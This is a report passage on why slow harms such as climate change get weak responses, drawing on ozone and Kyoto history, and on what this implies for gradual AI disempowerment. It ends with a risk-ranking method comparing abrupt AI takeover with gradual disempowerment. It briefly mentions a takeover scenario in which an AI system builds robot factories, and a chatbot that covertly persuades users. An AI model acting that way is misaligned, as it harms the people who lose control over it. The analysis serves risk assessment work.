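Climate change is the best-studied gradual danger, and governments have been slow to respond to it. Some psychologists say this is because a harm that builds up over decades does not frighten people. Gradual warming is easy to overlook, but the ozone layer was also thinning slowly and invisibly, and governments agreed to protect it within 13 years of scientists' first warnings. The difference suggests that the cost of acting, and who would have to pay it, mattered at least as much as how people perceived the danger.

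### Slow, statistical and without a villain

In *If only gay sex caused global warming*, published in the Los Angeles Times, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert (2006) complained that nobody seemed to care that melting ice sheets could flood the World Trade Center site. He thought people would care more if the threat involved villains. A blog post, *4 reasons voters don't demand climate change action* (2011), lists his four explanations: nobody causes climate change on purpose, it does not provoke moral outrage, it threatens the distant future, and it gets worse gradually.

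Only the last of these concerns gradual change, and Gilbert's best-known comparison does not support it. He wrote that people worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which kills 250,000 to 500,000. But influenza also kills within days or weeks, so the comparison suggests that people respond to hostile intent. If an enemy state were deliberately warming the planet over 50 years, people would probably be outraged despite the slow pace.

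Elke Weber, who later helped to replicate the 1978 study of risk perception, gave a fuller explanation in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She argues that people protect themselves when they feel worried and rarely act on calculation alone. They can learn about a danger from their own experience or from descriptions such as statistics. Weber thinks experience worries people more, but few people had yet experienced serious harm that they could connect with global warming.

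Weber and two colleagues had shown that the two ways of learning can lead to opposite choices. Participants chose between a deck of cards that always paid $9 and a deck in which 90% of the cards paid $10 and the rest paid nothing. Both decks paid $9 on average. Only 24% chose the certain $9 when they learned about the decks by drawing cards, compared with 72% when they saw the odds in a pie chart. People who draw cards see few that pay nothing, and they give most weight to their latest draws, so the risk of getting nothing seems small.

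Rare weather disasters can mislead people in the same way. If a destructive storm has a 2% chance of hitting a town each year, someone who lives there for 30 years has a 55% chance of never seeing one. Even if warming doubled the yearly chance to 4%, they would still have a 29% chance of never seeing one.

This part of Weber's argument has a gap. The card experiment suggests that people who rely on descriptions give rare dangers too much weight. Most people know about climate change from descriptions, so they might be expected to worry about it too much. Weber notes that people sometimes ignore a small described risk completely, as when they decline flood insurance, and suggests that whether they ignore a risk or give it too much weight may depend on how dreadful or unfamiliar it seems. In 2006, this explanation was a reasonable conjecture.

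Weber also considers how climate change would score on Slovic's two factors. Someone who imagines a slow rise in average temperatures may see it as well understood and controllable, since a person who finds Florida too hot can move to Vancouver, and it would then score low on both factors. Only rapid, catastrophic change, or hardship for future generations, seems likely to evoke dread. The same danger could therefore score quite differently depending on whether people picture it as gradual or abrupt.

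People have a further reason to put off acting when a harm is years away. In studies, people discount a cost heavily when it moves from today to next year, but much less when it moves from five years away to six. Under a simple formula with this pattern, a cost *t* years away counts for 1/(1 + *t*) of its full size. Moving the cost from now to next year halves its weight, while moving it from year five to year six reduces its weight by only 14%. But this discounting depends on when a harm arrives, not how gradually, so people who discount this way would also give little weight to a flood that destroyed a city in one night in 2080.

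Weber warns that trying to frighten people about climate change could make them worry less about other dangers. In one experiment, Argentine farmers who received an unfavorable seasonal forecast became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. Farmers who worried more about one also tended to worry less about the other (correlations of about −0.5). In the Clearer Thinking survey, however, people who worried more about one AI concern usually worried more about the rest. So a fixed supply of worry is at most part of the explanation.

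People may also stop after taking one precaution, which Weber calls the "single action bias". Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or insure their crops. This could be a bias, but farmers with stored grain may also need insurance less.

### Terrorism and climate change

Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, asks why Americans supported strong measures against terrorism after the September 11 attacks but remained fairly indifferent to climate change. In his view, people roughly compare costs and benefits, but their psychology distorts the comparison. They can easily recall a terrorist attack, the attackers outrage them, and strong feelings make them neglect how unlikely another attack is. They also give little weight to distant benefits. Sunstein concludes that Americans will support major action on climate change only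 if it seems cheap, or if new information, perhaps from a conspicuous disaster, convinces them that they have much to gain fairly soon.

Polls from the time fit the claim that Americans were not very concerned. Sunstein (2007) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Americans ranked the environment twelfth among the country's most important problems. Among environmental problems, they ranked climate change ninth, well below damage to the ozone layer, even though countries had already cut emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals by more than 95%.

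Comparing responses to terrorism and climate change can't isolate the effect of speed, because the two differ in too many other ways. Terrorist attacks are sudden, but they are also carried out deliberately by identifiable people, and fighting terrorism doesn't require most people to change how they heat their homes or travel to work. A better test would vary how sudden the same warming appears, and two studies come close to doing this.

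### What people count as normal weather

Weber (2010), in *What shapes perceptions of climate change?*, points out that people struggle to detect climate change from their own experience because the climate changes slowly and weather varies from day to day. They also need a standard of normal weather to compare current conditions with. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly that standard shifts. They analyzed more than 2 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, by county and week, to see when people commented on the weather.

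People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season. If the same unusual temperatures returned year after year, they soon posted less about them. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced roughly two to eight years earlier, not against a longer historical record. Their baseline shifted within a few years of one person's life, much faster than the shifting baselines Pauly described.

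A short calculation shows why such a moving standard could hide climate change. If a place warms by *r* degrees a year and people compare each year with the weather *L* years before, the warming they notice is

noticed warming = r × L

If a place warms by 0.03 °C a year and people's sense of normal lags five years behind, they always notice 0.15 °C of warming, even after 50 years, when the place has warmed by 1.5 °C. They notice more only if the warming speeds up. Moore and colleagues used climate models and similarly found that temperatures will look only slightly unusual against this moving standard, and not clearly different from normal at any time this century.

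People had not necessarily adapted to the weather. Moore and colleagues also measured the emotional tone of the posts and found that extreme temperatures still made it more negative after people had stopped remarking on them. People apparently still disliked the conditions but no longer thought them worth mentioning. This is strong evidence about conversation on one platform, whose users are not typical of the country. It is weaker evidence about belief, because someone can find a warm February ordinary and still know from the news that the planet is warming.

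In a 2025 article, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether the same trend seems worse when it looks sudden. Some participants saw a graph of a town's winter temperatures rising slowly and unevenly over several decades. Others saw a graph of whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The lake froze for many winters in a row, then often did not freeze in later years. Both graphs reflected equivalent warming.

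In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher than those who saw the temperature data (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time. Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested that the lake data created an illusion of a sudden shift.

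This study may come closer than any other to showing that suddenness itself raises perceived severity. The total change was equivalent, no enemy was involved, and nobody had to predict whether society would respond. But the effect is moderate, and may be partly because a lake is easier to picture than an average temperature. The study also measured only how seriously people took a graph, and didn't test what they were willing to pay or vote for.

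### Why the ozone layer got a treaty

Slow and invisible dangers do not always leave people indifferent, since people did not ignore ozone depletion. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, could destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. The extra light would cause skin cancer, mostly years later. Nobody could see the ozone or feel it disappear.

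According to Sunstein, Americans quickly cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans. In 1985 scientists reported an ozone "hole" over Antarctica, where ozone had fallen by about 40% since 1957. Two years later, countries meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out.

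The sociologist Sheldon Ungar explains the different responses to the ozone hole and climate change by how people understood the two problems. Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, assumes that most people know little science and need familiar images to make sense of a scientific threat. In a passage quoted in The New American's *Ozone hole again in the news but minus the alarmism*, he describes a damaged shield that lets in lethal rays, an image people already knew from science-fiction films. The ozone hole also produced what he calls a "hot crisis", a feeling of immediate and concrete danger in everyday life, while climate change had neither a familiar image nor that sense of danger.

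Ungar explains how a slow danger can seem sudden. The ozone layer had thinned over decades, but the word "hole" suggests that something has opened, much as an unfrozen lake seems to mark a break in the climate. American officials also warned in 1985 that ozone concentrations might suddenly collapse. European leaders, who still opposed a treaty, accused them of scaremongering.

However, the image of a hole cannot explain why Americans gave up spray cans in the 1970s, several years before anyone discovered the ozone hole. People in most European countries faced the same invisible danger but were relatively indifferent to it at first, and their governments accepted chemical companies' argument that controls would be expensive. Something besides the nature of the hazard must have led Americans to respond sooner.

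### Costs and benefits

Sunstein thinks the main difference was what each country expected to gain and lose. The table shows the estimates he gives for the United States, in billions of dollars. The Kyoto Protocol was the 1997 agreement that required wealthy countries to limit greenhouse gases.

| Policy | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | $170 |
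| US meets the Montreal limits alone | 1,373 | 21 | $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | $0.04 |
| US meets the Kyoto limits alone | 0 | 325 | $0 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but the gap is too large for inflation to matter. The Environmental Protection Agency expected ozone depletion to cause more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The United States would therefore have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, whose estimates Sunstein uses for Kyoto, calculated that the agreement would reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100, partly because China and India did not have to cut their emissions.

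Five million deaths over almost 180 years average about 28,000 a year, most of them far in the future. The US government still decided that preventing this slow harm was worth the money. Sunstein reports that a study by the president's economic advisers helped settle a dispute within the Reagan administration in favor of strong controls.

In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, Grundmann (2012) rejects this account. He argues that officials and scientists from several agencies pushed the treaty through despite long resistance from the White House, and that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive. American manufacturers already faced controls at home and wanted their European competitors to face the same rules. European opposition weakened after Germany's Green Party entered parliament. Grundmann and Sunstein both rely on a history by Richard Benedick, an American diplomat, but draw different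 conclusions from it.

Their disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a coalition may have made the treaty feasible and the economic study may then have removed the last objections. Grundmann himself stresses that substitutes for CFCs quickly became available, which kept the cost of the treaty low. DuPont, the world's largest producer, dismissed the danger as "purely speculative" in the 1970s but supported international limits in 1986, after the industry had made progress on substitutes. Sunstein says the company's reasons remain unclear, but it could expect to sell the new products worldwide.

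Perception also plays a larger part in Sunstein's account than the table suggests. He thinks the benefits seemed large partly because skin cancer was easy to imagine and the ozone hole caught the public's attention. Consumers could also respond by giving up spray cans, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up cars. Vividness and the small sacrifice both encouraged action on ozone, so this one success cannot show which of them was necessary.

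The Kyoto estimates have weaknesses of their own. Magraw (2008) argues that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, which arises from a much broader set of activities than ozone depletion and requires many more kinds of response. The results also depend heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future benefits. At 2%, a benefit of $100 that arrives in 100 years is worth about $14 today, but at 5% it is worth 76 cents. Choosing the higher rate can therefore lead an analyst who feels no dread to conclude that a slow harm matters little.

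### Who would have paid

Even people who fully understand a danger may fail to prevent it if each country wants the others to pay. Suppose that ten countries can each spend 3 units of money to cut their emissions, and that each country's cut brings a benefit worth 1 unit to every country, including itself. If all ten act, each spends 3 and gets back 10, a net gain of 7. But a country gets back only 1 from its own cut, so whatever the others do, it is better off by 2 if it does nothing. If all ten do nothing, each misses out on the gain of 7. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

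In practice the problem was worse, because the countries were not equal. The table combines countries' shares of world carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 with Nordhaus and Boyer's projections of the damage from 2.5 °C of warming, both taken from Sunstein.

| Country | Share of emissions | Projected damage, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.6% | 0.45% |
| China | 14.7% | 0.22% |
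| Russia | 5.7% | −0.65% (a gain) |
| India | 5.6% | 4.93% |
| Japan | 3.9% | 0.50% |

The two largest emitters expected to lose little from climate change, so they had little reason to pay for emissions cuts that would mostly protect others. A global carbon tax or trading scheme would make the cuts cheaper, but Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the US Congressional Budget Office, point out that it would be much less likely to change who benefits.

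These projections are old, and other economists estimated much higher damage. Nearly all of the American figure comes from the risk of a sudden climate catastrophe, which Nordhaus and Boyer thought would cost the United States about 22% of its GDP. Without that risk, they put the impact of 2.5 °C of gradual warming close to zero. By these estimates, Americans would have had good reason to worry mainly about abrupt climate change.

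Greater public worry did not reliably lead to lower emissions. In a 2006 poll, people in Spain and Japan were more concerned about climate change than Americans were. Yet between 1990 and 2003, Spain's emissions rose by 42%, although its target allowed a rise of only 15%, and Japan's rose by 13%, although its target required a 6% cut. American emissions also rose by 13%. The deadlines were still some years away, and the European Union later met its joint target. But in the meantime, economic growth seems to have influenced emissions more than worry did.

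Companies also had more to lose than they did with CFCs, and they fought harder. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to an average family's energy bill. An industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household. Sunstein considers the industry's figures "wildly inflated", but they got a lot of publicity.

By 2012 Sunstein was more hopeful. According to Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012), he wrote that economists of diverse views agreed that the benefits of a sensible climate agreement would greatly outweigh its costs. If so, the world was failing to reach an agreement worth making. That could happen because people did not see the benefits, but the example of the ten countries shows that it could also happen if everyone saw them clearly.

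### Wide support for action

Most people say they are willing to help fight climate change, which suggests that a lack of alarm is not the main obstacle. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, and 89% wanted their government to do more.

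On average, the respondents thought that only 43% of people in their country would give 1% of their income, 26 percentage points below the true figure. This is also an error of perception, but about other people rather than the danger. Someone willing to contribute may hold back because they expect most others not to contribute, just as a country may refuse to cut its emissions alone.

The survey took place in 2021 and 2022, after decades of warnings and many extreme weather events, so it cannot show that people were equally willing in 1997. Saying yes to an interviewer is also easier than paying, and 1% of income may be less than an ambitious policy would cost. In 2006, strong majorities of Americans opposed higher taxes on gasoline and electricity as a way to reduce climate change.

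Perception was therefore probably a larger obstacle in the early years than it is now. Slow warming gave people little reason to demand action, which made it easier for companies and governments to delay. Large majorities now say they want more action, but emissions are still far from zero. Making people more afraid would not by itself replace every coal plant and gas boiler or settle which countries should pay.

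### What carries over to gradual AI harm

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk to climate change, and the two are alike in that many small contributions add up to a large harm. But the history of climate policy is a guide to gradual AI harm only where the two problems are alike, so the table compares them on six points. The last column gives this report's judgment of whether each difference should make the response to AI faster or slower than the response to climate change.

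| Feature | Climate change | Gradual AI harm | Likely effect on the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Several decades to centuries | Perhaps one or two decades | Earlier notice, but less time to act |
| Measurability | Good, from thermometers and gas samples | Good for jobs, poor for influence and shared knowledge | Slower |
| Agreement among experts | Strong on the cause | Weak on how likely the worst outcomes are | Slower |
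| Visible culprits | Billions of emitters, some very large companies | Few developers, but very many users | Faster for rules on developers |
| Concentrated benefits | Large for fossil fuel companies | Large for AI companies and their owners | About the same, or slower |
| Substitutes | Scarce at first, then cheaper | Available at first, then scarcer | Easier early, harder later |

If people judged their influence against what they had about five years before, as in the calculation for weather, a steady loss over 100 years would never look larger than 5% of the total, while the same loss over 20 years would look like 25%. People would therefore be more likely to notice gradual disempowerment than global warming, although nobody has measured how quickly they get used to losing influence.

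They would also have less time to respond. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first paper on CFCs, which is usually considered a quick success. The Kyoto Protocol came into force in 2005, 17 years after the United Nations declared climate change a common concern. If disempowerment took 20 years and was recognized as a problem in its first year, it would be more than half complete by the time countries signed an agreement as quickly as they did in Montreal, and almost over if they took as long as they did with Kyoto.

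No instrument can measure human influence over a government the way a thermometer measures temperature. Unemployment statistics make economic harm easier to track, but they may not show which jobs AI eliminated. The lake experiment suggests that a simple yes-or-no indicator would make a gradual loss more noticeable. For example, a government could publish each year whether its main agencies had managed to work for a week without AI. But if the threshold for such an indicator were badly chosen, it could cause alarm about a minor change or hide a major one.

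Expert agreement is useful, but neither the ozone case nor the climate case shows that it decides the outcome. Congress gave regulators power over CFCs in 1977, before scientists had measured any ozone loss, while strong agreement about climate change did not produce rapid emissions cuts. Disagreement mainly helps those who want to delay. DuPont could call the danger speculative in the 1970s. An AI company could say the same about disempowerment today with more justification, because the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues disagreed most about the likelihood of catastrophe.

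AI falls between the two environmental cases in how easily people can identify who is responsible. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, just as relatively few made CFCs, so regulators know whom to approach and the public knows whom to blame. This would help with harms that developers can prevent, such as a chatbot that covertly persuades its users. But disempowerment would come mostly from the many companies, ministries and armies that replaced people with AI for ordinary reasons. In that respect it looks more like climate change, with no villain of the kind Gilbert thought people needed.

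The people who gain from AI also have stronger reasons to resist controls than the makers of CFCs had. CFCs were not especially profitable, and DuPont could sell their replacements. An AI company that sold fewer systems for replacing workers might have nothing equally profitable to sell instead. Users also gain from cheap services, so voters may resist controls as Americans resisted gasoline taxes.

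The most important difference between the two cases may be their substitutes. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become much cheaper since governments began to negotiate about the climate, so acting late costs less than it otherwise would have. The obvious substitute for an AI system that makes decisions is a person, but human work becomes relatively more expensive as AI improves, and people lose skills they no longer practice. Waiting for cheaper alternatives has some merit for climate change, but a government that did the same with AI could find that it had nobody left to do the work.

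Countries would also have more reason to act alone than they do on climate change. A country that cuts its emissions alone pays the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit, but one that kept people in charge of its courts, ministries and police would get most of the benefit, because its citizens would keep their influence. Its position would be closer to that of the United States in 1987, which stood to gain from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did.

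That advantage could disappear if states compete as Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a rival that automated might come to dictate the policies of a country that didn't. Each government would then have a reason to automate even if it fully understood the danger and its voters were afraid. An agreement could remove that pressure only if it included the strongest competitors. The Kyoto Protocol placed no limits on the two largest emitters, because China had no obligations under it and the United States never ratified it.

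## How can sudden and gradual AI risks be compared?

People can compare sudden and gradual AI risks by describing both in the same terms and judging how likely, large and permanent each loss would be before ranking them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method of this kind around 2000, and the US government has since used it to rank hazards as different as terrorism and invasive species. Nobody appears to have applied it to AI catastrophes, but readers can use its main ideas themselves.

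### Deliberative risk ranking

The Carnegie Mellon team, which included Baruch Fischhoff, wanted the public to help governments decide which risks to tackle first. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* that most earlier risk-ranking exercises had described risks inconsistently, which made them hard to compare, and that nobody had tested whether the rankings were valid or reproducible.

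In their method, experts choose the risks and a list of attributes, such as deaths in an average year, deaths in the worst single event and how well scientists understand the risk. They then write a summary sheet for each risk in a standard format, so readers see the same kinds of facts about each one.

Groups of 8 to 20 people use the sheets in a workshop that lasts five or six hours, according to RAND's *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, a presentation by a research organization that later adapted the method. Each participant first ranks the risks as a whole, which researchers call a holistic ranking. Participants then rank the attributes by importance, and the organizers calculate the ranking of risks that these priorities imply. In its simplest form, the calculation is a weighted sum:

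score of a risk = weight₁ × attribute₁ + weight₂ × attribute₂ + …

Participants compare the calculated ranking with their own, which they can then revise. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking, but each participant also gives a final individual ranking, which may differ from the group's.

Suppose someone ranks terrorist bombings above pandemic influenza but gives the most weight to yearly deaths. The summary sheets in one American exercise estimated 10 deaths a year from bombings and 4,000 from pandemics, so a ranking calculated from their weights would probably put influenza first. They then have to decide whether to change their own ranking or admit that something besides yearly deaths matters more to them.

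*A Standard Multi-Attribute Representation of Policy Options* explains that people don't have ready-made answers to unfamiliar questions and must construct them from their general values, which can bias the results. This is a serious problem when people are asked to judge gradual disempowerment, since few have thought about how bad it would be.

Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the method by having 218 risk managers rank 22 health and safety risks at an invented middle school. The holistic and calculated rankings were reasonably consistent, and participants were satisfied with the results. They often ranked the risks similarly even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Consistency and agreement were lower for a set of risks the researchers called high-variance, so good results on ordinary hazards do not guarantee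 good results on AI. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* found similar consistency among Chinese participants, but consistent rankings can still be wrong.

### Bombs, earthquakes and influenza

Lundberg and Willis (2015), in *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*, describe how they prepared summary sheets on ten hazards to the United States, using 17 attributes and estimates from 137 documents. The hazards differ in speed. A bomb kills immediately, influenza kills days after infection, and the economic damage from an oil spill can last for decades.

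Twenty-six people ranked the hazards in three workshops. In 2013, a nationally representative panel of 528 people ranked the same hazards in an online survey. The survey respondents also received a summary and a table of data, but they did not go through the workshop process. The table of rankings shows six of the ten hazards, and a rank of 1 means the greatest concern.

| Hazard | Estimated deaths per year | Duration of economic damage | Average rank in workshops | Average rank in survey |
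|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 4,000 | Months to years | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Earthquakes | 100 | Months to decades | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 200 | Years | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Terrorist bombings | 10 | Weeks to months | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Oil spills | 1 | Months to decades | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | 0 | Days to weeks | 9.2 | 5.0 |

Influenza ranked first in the workshops, while bombings ranked first in the survey. The workshop ranking of the ten hazards correlated at 0.83 with yearly deaths and 0.58 with the most deaths in a single event, compared with 0.35 and 0.17 for the survey ranking. Hazards with longer-lasting economic damage tended to rank higher in the workshops (0.51) but lower in the survey (−0.34). With ten hazards, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so only the workshop ranking's correlation with yearly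 deaths is strong evidence of a relationship.

*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) concludes from this comparison that the deliberative method produces better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias. That is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the workshops or the survey, and the 26 workshop participants were not representative of the country. The workshops also had people do a calculation from the attributes, which would tend to bring their rankings closer to the attributes even if their judgment did not improve. And someone who ranks bombings high because terrorists intend to kill may care about intent rather than be biased.

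Workshop participants also came to agree more. In the Pittsburgh group, the average correlation between two participants' rankings rose from 0.29 at the start to 0.77 at the end. They may have learned from one another, or some may have gone along with the majority. Across the three workshops, final rankings depended more on the group's ranking than on a participant's own first ranking (regression coefficients of 0.66 and 0.36).

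None of these ten hazards is as slow as gradual disempowerment. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes a closer case, in which the Department of Homeland Security compared terrorism with illegal flows of drugs and weapons and with the spread of diseases, pests and invasive species. In *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, Willis, Tighe and colleagues (2018) adapted the method's summary sheets to cover both "discrete events" and "persistent phenomena", from nuclear attacks to drought and human trafficking. Their sheets give deaths for both an average year and the worst single episode, so that readers can see both steady harms and rare disasters.

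Willis and colleagues also give three reasons why people disagree about priorities: they define a risk differently, know different facts, or care about different things. Good summary sheets should reduce disagreement about definitions and facts, and leave disagreement about values. Much disagreement about gradual disempowerment may be about definitions, because one person imagines a comfortable retirement and another imagines people who cannot afford food.

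### Three checks without a workshop

A reader can start by giving an abrupt takeover and gradual disempowerment the same ending, so that they differ only in speed. There are two useful pairs to imagine:

- Humans lose all influence in a week or over 30 years, and in both cases they live comfortably but can never regain control.
- Humans die out in a day or over 30 years, and in both cases nobody can prevent it once it has begun.

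If the sudden version still seems worse in both pairs, speed itself is probably affecting the judgment.

Another check is to separately grade the probability of the catastrophe, its size, its permanence and the warning people would get. Size covers how many people lose something and how much each loses. Permanence differs from duration, because a dictatorship can last 30 years and still give way to a democracy.

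The scales behind the dread and unknown factors leave out permanence, which Slovic later helped to measure for damage to nature. In *Characterizing Perception of Ecological Risk*, McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic (1995) asked 68 students to rate 65 items, including floods, pesticides and global warming. Separate scales covered how reversible the effects were, how long they lasted, how soon they would appear and how predictable they were. The researchers developed these scales from focus groups, in which people expressed sadness, anger, disgust and frustration about ecological harm, some of them close to tears, but never personal fear. People can therefore care deeply about a harm without dreading it, and a comparison that relied on dread would leave out that concern.

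Grading warning separately risks counting it twice. If a reader has already given gradual disempowerment a low probability because people would have time to stop it, the reader should not mark it down again for the long warning. Warning is also different from knowledge of how bad the harm will be. Willis and colleagues combine the two in a single grade for "predictability", although they describe them as unrelated. For AI it would be better to grade them separately, since disempowerment might give decades of warning while people could still only guess how bad it would eventually be.

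Finally, a reader can describe the slow harm as a contrast between before and after. The frozen-lake experiment suggests that people take a trend more seriously when they see it this way. For gradual disempowerment, the description might start in 2030, when a finance minister can reject an AI system's budget and have officials write another. By 2060, no official knows how to write a budget, and the minister has no power to refuse the system's.

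A contrast can also exaggerate, especially if it leaves out what people have gained, such as better medicine or higher incomes. It therefore also helps to do the opposite with the takeover in AI 2027 and describe it as a series of small steps, from the decision to keep using Agent-4 to the building of robot factories. If rewording the same facts changes a reader's ranking, the ranking depends partly on presentation, and the four separate grades are a better guide than the first impression.

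### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an abrupt takeover has a 2% chance of happening and would be permanent 90% of the time, while gradual disempowerment has a 10% chance and would be permanent 30% of the time. The chance of a permanent loss is

chance that it happens × chance that it is permanent

The last column of the table shows what happens if disempowerment is only half as likely to be permanent.

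| Invented figures | Abrupt takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Disempowerment, half as permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it is permanent if it happens | 90% | 30% | 15% |
| Chance of permanent loss | 1.8% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Chance of temporary loss | 0.2% | 7% | 8.5% |

With the original figures, gradual disempowerment is the more likely cause of a permanent loss, even though a takeover would be much harder to reverse. With the lower figure for permanence, a takeover is the more likely cause. The two are equally likely if gradual disempowerment has an 18% chance of being permanent, since 10% × 18% is 1.8%. Two people who agree on how likely each catastrophe is could therefore rank them differently if one is more confident that people can correct a gradual loss.

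This comparison ignores temporary losses, which may be a mistake if they last for decades. Suppose a temporary loss is a tenth as bad as a permanent one. Using the lower figure for permanence, the scores are

takeover: 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.82

disempowerment: 1.5 + 0.1 × 8.5 = 2.35

Disempowerment now ranks first again, and stays first unless a temporary loss is less than about 4% as bad as a permanent one. So even if people would recover from disempowerment, its rank also depends on how much they would suffer before they did.

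### Guesses, values and interactions

Real estimates of these probabilities would be little better than guesses. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that some experts consider a loss of control within several years implausible, while others consider it likely. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, examined AI alongside other global threats, such as supervolcanoes and asteroids. According to *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, which lists the key findings, the uncertainties about AI were too large to judge confidently how much its risk was changing.

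Even hazards with a long history are hard to rank. Lundberg and Willis gave low and high estimates for each of their ten hazards, and the ranges for yearly deaths overlapped in 26 of the 45 possible pairs. In the worked example, a reader who thought the chance of a takeover could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8% would get a chance of permanent loss between 0.45% and 7.2%. That range includes the 3% for disempowerment, so the reader could not say which risk was greater. The calculation would still help the reader find out which estimates the ranking depends on.

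Better estimates would not settle every disagreement, because the weights are value judgments. The worked example treats all permanent losses as equally bad, but many readers would consider the takeover worse if it killed everyone and disempowerment left people comfortable but powerless. With the original figures and temporary losses left out, the two risks are equal if permanent disempowerment is 60% as bad as extinction (1.8 ÷ 3). People who accept these figures should therefore rank disempowerment first if they think it is 80% as bad as extinction, but the takeover first if they think it is 20% as bad.

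Grading each risk on its own can also hide the ways in which one makes another more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that institutions' dependence on AI can weaken protection against a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe can speed up disempowerment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a takeover has a 10% chance if people have already been gradually disempowered and a 1.1% chance if they have not. With a 10% chance of disempowerment, the overall chance of a takeover is

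0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1.1% ≈ 2%

The risk of a takeover is still 2%, but half of it now comes from futures in which people had already lost much of their influence. Preventing disempowerment would cut the risk to 1.1%. A reader who looked only at the separate grades would miss this benefit, and might spend too little on the slow problem even if a takeover was their main concern.

The choice of which risks to rank can also hide such connections. Willis and colleagues left climate change off their list because it affects other hazards, such as floods and hurricanes, and they wanted to rank the hazards themselves. Under the same rule, an analyst might leave out epistemic erosion because much of its harm would come from making other failures harder to notice and correct. Summary sheets for AI risks could show these connections by listing the other catastrophes each risk makes more likely.
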